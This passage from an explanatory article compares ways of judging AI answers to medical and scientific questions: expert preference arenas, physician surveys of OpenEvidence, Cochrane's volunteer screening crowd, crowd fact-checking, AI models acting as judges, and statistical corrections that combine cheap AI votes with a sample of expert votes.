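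It can't fully explain the difference, because OpenEvidence still led on HealthBench when Feng and colleagues' physicians judged the answers. In the *Nature Medicine* study, where AI models graded the HealthBench answers, OpenEvidence scored 62.6 out of 100 and the general models scored 77 to 88. The criteria don't fully explain the difference either. Oermann's group asked about clarity, which tends to favor fluent general models, and Feng and colleagues asked about sources, a strength of OpenEvidence. But both groups asked about accuracy and completeness, and still got opposite results.

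Product versions may matter more. Both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenEvidence has no public version numbers and may have improved between them. Feng and colleagues also obtained OpenEvidence's answers through its programming interface, because copying them from the website can spoil the formatting or cut off text. If Oermann's group had to copy the answers, some may have looked worse than they were.

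Some of Feng and colleagues' results suggest that physicians' ratings of particular qualities partly reflected their general impression. In the main analysis, physicians gave OpenEvidence its biggest lead (38.8 points) on the quality of its sources, even though they couldn't see citations or the reference list and the text only sometimes named a guideline. They may also have rated answers as more accurate because they were longer, even though longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. Claude's accuracy margin was +7 points when its answer was the longer of the two and −21 when it was the shorter. OpenEvidence had a positive margin whether its answer was longer or shorter, so length alone doesn't explain its win.

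Neither study establishes which product makes fewer errors, because both collected physicians' opinions and neither compared the real-world answers with a verified list of facts. Only Oermann's group asked about safety, and it found no statistically significant differences. But in written comments, its physicians pointed out omissions relevant to safety, especially in answers from OpenEvidence and Google's AI search summaries.

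In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians made 1,315 comparisons between the company's own tool, DoxGPT, and competing tools. In 67% of them, the physicians rated the clinical answers as nearly the same or one as only slightly better. Among those who had a preference, DoxGPT came out well ahead. A small difference in quality can therefore produce a large lead in votes, and buyers should be wary of a lead that a vendor measured itself.

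### What SciArena's voters wrote

When SciArena's users explained their votes, they mentioned citation quality most often (23.4%) and factual accuracy rarely (5.0%, or about 49 explanations). They also mentioned completeness and depth (19.1%), directly answering the question (16.3%), structure and readability (13.2%), and a preference for recent papers (4.8%).

These categories overlap. Ai2 defined citation quality to include whether the cited papers exist, but it also listed invented references under factual accuracy. Some of the 23.4% may therefore be complaints about false information. Other comments about citations could mean only that a voter wanted original research rather than a review.

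The 5.0% could mean that one answer contained a decisive error in about 5% of pairs and voters always noticed it, or that there was such an error in 25% of pairs and voters noticed it one time in five. Readers can't tell from the comments which is true.

Experts seem to check answers too little. Huang and colleagues' specialists accepted many planted false claims even though they had to catch them to earn full pay, and SciArena's users had no such incentive. When Xu and colleagues required experts to justify every choice, the experts mentioned accuracy 36 times in 50 explanations. They were judging older answers with more errors, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but people seem to discuss accuracy more when asked to examine an answer closely.

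On the other hand, SciArena gave both models the same passages, so they may often have made the same mistakes or none. An error that both answers share can't decide a vote, however carefully the voter reads. SciArena could have separated these explanations by asking voters whether they had opened the cited papers and whether they had found an error in either answer. If most of those who opened papers found nothing wrong, accuracy rarely decided votes because errors were rare.

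### Familiar styles and popular topics

Experts may also favor answers that resemble what they already read. In Real-POCQi, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 among those without one. Feng and colleagues hid the products' names, but regular users might still have recognized the style or found it comfortable. They may also have become users because they value the same qualities they rewarded in the survey. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since physicians without accounts preferred OpenEvidence too.

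Something similar could happen with scientific ideas. A specialist expects an answer to cite the field's best-known papers and may mark it down for leaving them out, even if newer work has corrected those papers. An answer based on a minority view could look wrong to most judges in the field. The evidence for this is indirect, and some SciArena voters explicitly preferred newer papers. But a majority vote among experts would make the problem worse, because it removes the judgments that differ from the prevailing view.

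Popular topics also count for more in a combined ranking. General internal medicine supplied 35% of MedArena's questions, while cardiology and infectious diseases supplied 7% each, so a model that is weak in cardiology could still rank near the top. The leading model differed by field. GPT-4o did best on questions about medical images, with 24 comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in neurology, with 13, but these are too few for a reliable ranking. In LitReview Arena, the organizers chose topics from highly cited surveys, so a field too new to have such a survey could not appear.

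Giving each field equal weight would reduce the imbalance but make scores for small fields noisier. It wouldn't help with minority views within a field, so organizers could also recruit judges from rival schools of thought and report their votes separately.

### Factual audits alongside votes

Organizers can keep the preference votes and add a separate fact check. An auditor would take a sample of answers, look up the important claims and record serious errors and omissions, without judging which answer is better. The auditor should not be someone who voted on those answers, since a person who missed a problem while voting could miss it again. Checking claims against sources also gives an unpopular but well-supported answer a fairer chance. However, an audit that uses official guidelines as its standard will favor established views, as the guidelines do.

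Some audits use cases with known answers. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined OpenEvidence's advice on how urgently patients need care and found that it tended to err on the side of caution. In an earlier test of this kind, ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. A physician comparing two fluent answers might miss such a pattern, because it shows up only over many cases.

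Audit results can also change a ranking. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a vote whenever the clinician had rated the rejected answer as safer or more accurate, then recalculated the scores, and several models changed places. But this method still only ranks models relative to each other, so the top model may be unsafe. It also can't correct errors that the clinician missed.

A firmer rule would set a maximum failure rate and rank only the models that stay below it. With a 10% limit on harmlessness failures, only four of the 12 models in MOOVE's table would qualify, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would replace GPT-OSS at the top. For a fair result, all the models would have to answer the same questions.

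Showing that failures are rare requires a large audit. If an auditor finds no failures in *n* answers, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. MOOVE's clinicians found no failures in general surgery, but they rated only 41 answers in that field, so the true rate could be as high as about 7%. To show that a model fails less than 1% of the time in a given field, an auditor would have to check about 300 of its answers and find no failures.

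## Trained crowds and AI models as substitutes

Checking 300 answers in every field would take a lot of expert time, but some of that work doesn't need an expert. Most people can learn to check whether a cited paper exists or whether its abstract contains a particular number, and AI models can compare answers for a tiny fraction of what an expert costs. But trained crowds and AI models make different kinds of mistakes.

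### Volunteers who screen medical papers

One well-documented trained crowd works for Cochrane, an international organization that reviews the evidence on medical treatments. Its reviewers need to find randomized controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, among many other papers. On Cochrane Crowd, a website that opened in 2016, volunteers read a paper's title and abstract and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it reports such a trial.

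*Working with a new kind of team* (Noel-Storr, 2019) describes how the site turns these answers into a verdict. Volunteers first work through 20 practice papers. Each real paper then needs the same answer from four different people in a row. If anyone disagrees or is unsure, the paper goes to a resolver, a highly experienced screener who makes the final decision.

To test the system, Cochrane had experts separately classify a month's worth of papers, 6,041 in total. The crowd found 99.1% of the trials, missing four, and rejected 99.0% of the other papers, wrongly accepting 58.

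Requiring four matching answers works because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If each volunteer is right 90% of the time, all four will be wrong about once in 10,000 papers. But all four will be right only 66% of the time, which would leave about a third of the papers to the resolvers. Cochrane's volunteers do better. Noel-Storr, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of Cochrane Crowd found that crowdsourcing produced accurate results*, report that 16.6% to 19.7% of papers needed an expert's decision, depending on the task. The volunteers therefore reached the 99% figures with help from experienced people.

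In a survey, many of the volunteers said they worked, taught or studied in a health-related field, so they aren't typical members of the public. Noel-Storr calls them a "reasonably 'expert' crowd".

### Harder screening questions

Later projects asked the volunteers whether a paper belonged in a particular review, which takes more judgment than recognizing a trial. Noel-Storr, Redmond and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review*, asked them to find studies of how health workers learn to monitor a baby's heartbeat during labor. Noel-Storr, Gartlehner and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, had them screen papers for four questions about COVID-19, including one on quarantine. Kennett, Chiocchia and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*,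 needed trials of repetitive exercises meant to change how people notice or interpret social situations.

| What the crowd looked for | Relevant papers found | Irrelevant papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Heartbeat-monitoring training, one resolver | 42 of 50 (84%) | 99% |
| Heartbeat-monitoring training, two resolvers | 48 of 50 (96%) | 98% |
| Four COVID-19 questions combined | 105 of 109 (96%) | 72% |
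| Exercises for social anxiety | 109 of 123 (89%) | 96% |

In the heartbeat project, the poor first result was due to the single resolver, not the volunteers. At least one volunteer had marked each of the 50 studies as relevant or unsure, but the resolver rejected eight of them. The researchers repeated the task with 85 new volunteers and two resolvers, and kept a disputed paper if either resolver chose to include it.

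The COVID-19 crowd found nearly all the relevant papers but also let through more than a quarter of the irrelevant ones, so the reviewers still had many to read. Kennett and colleagues, whose crowd missed 14 studies, blame the complexity of the question and the training, which had only five practice papers. They conclude that at least one reviewer may still have to screen every abstract.

### Pooling many weak judgments

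Nye, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes*, gave paid workers a more detailed task than the three-button choice that Cochrane Crowd volunteers make. The workers read abstracts of medical trials and marked every word that described the participants, treatments or outcomes. The resulting dataset, EBM-NLP, contains about 5,000 abstracts, each marked by at least three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two medical students marked 200 of the abstracts for comparison.

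Individual workers did badly when Nye and colleagues used the F1 score to compare their markings with the pooled markings of all workers. F1 is high only if a worker marks most of the right words and few wrong ones, and it reaches 1 for a perfect match. The average worker scored 0.30 for participants, 0.18 for treatments and 0.10 for outcomes. But the pooled markings scored 0.70, 0.68 and 0.59 against the students' markings.

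The results depended heavily on how the workers' markings were pooled. When Nye and colleagues kept only words that a majority of workers had marked as describing participants, 90% of those words were right, but they included just half of the words the students had marked. A statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability and takes neighboring words into account found 76% of the students' words, and 72% of the words it chose were right.

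The students didn't fully agree with each other either (kappa 0.62 to 0.71), and like the crowd they had the most trouble with outcomes. In a second stage, workers gave the marked words finer labels, such as age or sample size. Three medically trained freelancers reached an agreement of only 0.50 to 0.59 on this task.

Nye and colleagues also kept improving their crowd by blocking people who ignored the instructions and offering the best workers more money. For the second stage, they kept the participant labels of 118 workers and invited the top 67 to do the harder labels. Only 37 of those carried on, so by the end the "laypeople" were a small group with a lot of practice.

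### Crowds as fact-checkers

Researchers have also tested crowds on news stories and politicians' statements. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared crowd and professional ratings of 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk rated accuracy from only the headlines and opening lines. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers from both political sides matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other.

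This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average opinion of three professionals is a steadier target than the opinion of one. The result is still impressive for people who did no research. They could presumably tell which stories sounded implausible, which most adults can do reasonably well for news but few can do for claims about protein folding.

Allen and colleagues also balanced their groups politically, so that partisan mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out. Balancing can't correct a crowd's preference for long answers, because no large group of voters prefers short ones equally strongly.

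For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of judgments from online workers and found that the workers often agreed with experts and improved over time. *Trust the crowd* (2026) examines whether fact-checks by ordinary users persuade readers. These fact-checks reduced confidence in false claims as much as experts' did, but that result doesn't show how often the users were right.

### Why narrow questions work better

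Noel-Storr thinks that for a task like Cochrane's to work, "there must be a right and a wrong answer". Organizers can then write practice items, test people and find out whose answers deserve more weight. If the evidence is also on the screen, mistakes tend to come from haste or misreading, so different people get different items wrong, and pooling their answers removes most of the errors.

A vote on which of two scientific answers is better has none of these advantages. Organizers usually can't tell a volunteer that a vote was wrong, and features that mislead one voter, such as an answer's length, also mislead many others.

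Asking a narrow question isn't enough to make crowd judgments reliable. The Amazon workers in Krishna and colleagues' screening test only had to say whether a story supported a clause, and they got 62% right. Cochrane's volunteers had training, a shorter text and a reason to care, and no decision rested on one person's answer.

Much of a scientific answer can be broken into questions of this kind. In the polysemy example, a trained volunteer could check whether the cited abstract puts the change at 31 months. They could also find out whether the researchers had tested which meanings children knew or had looked them up in a lexical database, but it usually takes an expert to think of asking. The expert would also have to decide how much the problem matters and whether an important paper is missing.

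### AI judges and SciArena's votes

AI models can attempt the whole comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested how well they do this on SciArena-Eval, a set of 2,000 SciArena votes, 500 from each of four disciplines. The set excludes ties, and half its votes favor the first answer and half the second, so guessing would match 50% of the votes.

The best model, o3, matched 65.1% of the human votes. GPT-5 matched 63.2% when set to reason at length and 60.6% at its medium setting, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 57.5%. These are 2025 models, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

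Even for 2025, 65% agreement with the votes was unimpressive. By a rough calculation from SciArena's leaderboard, always picking the answer from the higher-ranked model would match about 61% of votes. The AI judges didn't know which model had written each answer, but the figure shows that they needed to detect little of the difference between individual answers to reach 65%.

No judge could score 100%, because the experts themselves agreed on only 82% of pairs. If each expert is right 90% of the time, which would produce that 82%, a perfect judge would match 90% of votes. For a judge that picks the better answer in a share *x* of pairs, the expected match is

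$$0.9x + 0.1(1-x)$$

Setting this equal to 65.1% gives *x* as about 69%. The estimate is rough because the 82% comes from a separate sample in which experts could also declare ties.

LitReview Arena provides evidence that AI judges' errors are not random. If o3's errors were random, it would be about as useful for ranking as a crowd that is right 70% of the time, and far cheaper.

### Human drafts in eighth place

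In LitReview Arena, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, judge 500 of their comparisons. It ranked the human-written drafts eighth among ten sources, although experts had ranked them first. On overall utility, the model's verdicts gave the human drafts 310 Elo points and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, whereas the experts' votes gave them 1,669 and 1,449.

Qwen's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.467 with the experts' ranking. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI judges, unless calibrated, agree poorly with experts.

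The published rankings suggest a narrower problem. Without the human drafts, Qwen and the experts ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.97. With the human drafts, the correlation is 0.64. (This is higher than the 0.467 that Zhao and colleagues reported, perhaps because they used only the experts' votes on the 500 sampled comparisons.) Qwen may therefore have been a decent judge of which AI system writes better reviews, at least when the systems differ as much as these did, but a very poor judge of AI-written reviews against human ones.

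Zhao and colleagues blame a taste for fluent, AI-like text, though length or formatting could also have played a part.

### Showing the judge what experts chose

To improve the judge, the same researchers built LitJudge, which gives an AI model some relevant examples before each comparison. It sees up to three pairs of drafts with a similar structure and three on similar topics, along with the experts' votes on them. It also sees three research gaps taken from human-written reviews. These are the rank correlations with the experts on overall utility:

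| Model acting as judge | Without examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |

The stronger models started higher and still gained a lot. Swapping two separate pairs of neighbors in a ranking of ten sources would produce a correlation of 0.976. In a small trial on biology reviews, matched examples raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.88.

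Matching the examples to the task explains only part of the gain. With the same number of randomly chosen examples, Qwen's correlation rose to 0.634, about half the full improvement.

The rest of the gain could also come from Qwen learning to favor human writing. Its biggest error was underrating human drafts, and the examples may mostly have taught it that human drafts tend to win. The research gaps all came from human-written reviews, which could have the same effect. A judge that learned to recognize human writing would score much higher on this measure without judging science any better. Recalculating the correlations for the nine AI systems alone would show how much of the gain remains.

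A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that LitJudge gets individual comparisons right. Zhao and colleagues describe these correlations in one passage as agreement with expert votes, but their tables show that they are correlations between rankings. Qwen without examples matched about 61% of individual votes on overall utility, but Zhao and colleagues give no equivalent figure for LitJudge.

### Mistakes that AI judges share

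Pooling judgments worked well for Cochrane, but a panel of several AI judges helps much less if the models make the same mistakes. They seem to on LitReview Arena, where two AI judges agreed with each other more often than Qwen agreed with the experts.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied this pattern in answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI models scored the same 1,182 answers. The table gives the average correlation between two judges' scores:

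| What they scored | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer did what the task required | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two questions, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but their judgments were much further from people's. Averaging more models only brought the result closer to what the models had in common. On a related set of health questions, training the models on human scores made them use more of the scale but barely changed which answers they rated higher.

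The models came closest to people on whether an answer did what the task required, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as the one question with a verifiable answer. The question of whether an answer contains made-up content also has a right answer in principle, but a judge has to know the facts or look them up. AI judges seem to share crowds' weakness on such questions, and both do better when they can find the answer in the text they are given.

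### Closer to laypeople than to experts

In 2024, AI judges' preferences also seemed to resemble those of laypeople. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 and ten lay users per field judged the same pairs.

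| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and the experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and the experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and the lay users | 80% | 80% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert appears to help slightly, but the gain of four percentage points may come from a changed result on just one of the 25 questions in each field. The gap between experts and lay users is larger, at four or five questions, but still small enough to call for a bigger study.

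The written explanations are more convincing. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it named the person's probable condition from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers a client could follow. One psychologist preferred a short answer partly because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

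Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers mostly train models on laypeople's preferences, so the models learn to judge like laypeople. That would also explain why asking the models for an expert's opinion changed so little.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert votes

A biased AI judge can still be useful if someone measures its bias. Experts can vote on a small random sample of the comparisons it has already judged. The organizers then compare the two sets of votes to estimate how much the AI judge favors one model, and adjust the total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

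Suppose that models A and B answer the same 10,000 questions, and an AI judge prefers A's answer 55% of the time. Experts then vote on 400 of the pairs, chosen at random:

| | Experts prefer A | Experts prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge prefers A | 164 | 60 |
| AI judge prefers B | 20 | 156 |

In this sample, the AI judge chose A 224 times (56%) and the experts did so 184 times (46%). The judge therefore favors A by 10 points, and the corrected share for A is

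$$55\% + (46\% - 56\%) = 45\%$$

The AI judge's result for A, 55% with a margin of error of one point, is precise but wrong. The experts' 400 votes alone give A 46%, but the margin of 4.9 points means A could still be ahead. The corrected figure has a margin of 4.4 points, just small enough to show that B is better. Reaching that margin with experts alone would take about 500 votes.

The correction works because the judge and the experts agreed on 320 of the 400 pairs. The difference between their votes is zero on all of those, so it varies less than the experts' votes do, and a small sample can pin it down more precisely. The uncertainty (variance) of the corrected share is roughly

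$$\frac{\text{variance of the judge's votes}}{10{,}000} + \frac{\text{variance of the expert–judge difference}}{400}$$

With a weaker judge, the second term grows. If the judge matched the experts only 65% of the time, as o3 did on SciArena-Eval, the simple correction would give a wider margin than ignoring the judge altogether. The remedy is to give the judge's votes less weight. If votes split evenly between A and B, the judge matches experts in a share *a* of pairs, and its own votes cost almost nothing, the best weighting makes 400 expert votes worth

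$$\frac{400}{1-(2a-1)^2}$$

votes from experts alone:

| AI judge matches experts | 400 expert votes are worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 440 |
| 80% | 625 |
| 90% | 1,110 |

A judge that agreed with SciArena's experts 82% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, would make 400 expert votes as useful as about 680. That would save around 40% of the expert budget, but experts would still have to cast most of the votes. A judge at o3's level would save less than 10%.

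The sample also has to come from the comparison the project wants to correct. Qwen ranked the AI systems nearly as the experts did but badly underrated human drafts, so a correction measured on two AI systems would have been useless for comparisons involving human drafts. The method also moves the result toward how experts would have voted, including any mistakes they share.

### Sending hard cases to experts

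A correction fixes the overall share but not the verdict on any single pair. Projects that need reliable individual verdicts can use cheap judges for the easy cases and experts for the difficult ones.

Cochrane does this in stages. As Marshall, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2018) explain in *Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials*, a program estimates how likely each paper is to report a trial and discards any with less than a 10% chance. Volunteers judge the rest, and resolvers settle disputes. By 2019 the program was handling around 70% of incoming papers, and about 15% of the papers volunteers judged needed a resolver. At those rates, the program would handle about 700 of every 1,000 new papers, volunteers would settle 255, and 45 would need a resolver.

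The same idea works less well with AI judges if disagreement between them is used to decide when to call an expert. On LitReview Arena, two AI judges disagreed about overall utility on roughly a quarter of pairs. If both judges are equally good and every vote picks a winner, each matches the expert on about half of those pairs, since only one of them can be right. A judge that matches experts on 61% of all pairs therefore matches them on only about 64% of the pairs where the two judges agree.

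Sending experts the quarter of pairs on which the two models disagreed would raise the share of verdicts that match an expert's from 61% to 73%, compared with 70% for a quarter chosen at random. Disagreement was hardly better than chance at finding mistakes, because the models often got the same pairs wrong.

When both AI judges make the same error, this system doesn't send the pair to an expert. Organizers can catch some of these errors by also sending experts a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree. If the experts agree with the AI judges on as few as 64% of the sampled pairs, the AI judges shouldn't decide such pairs alone.
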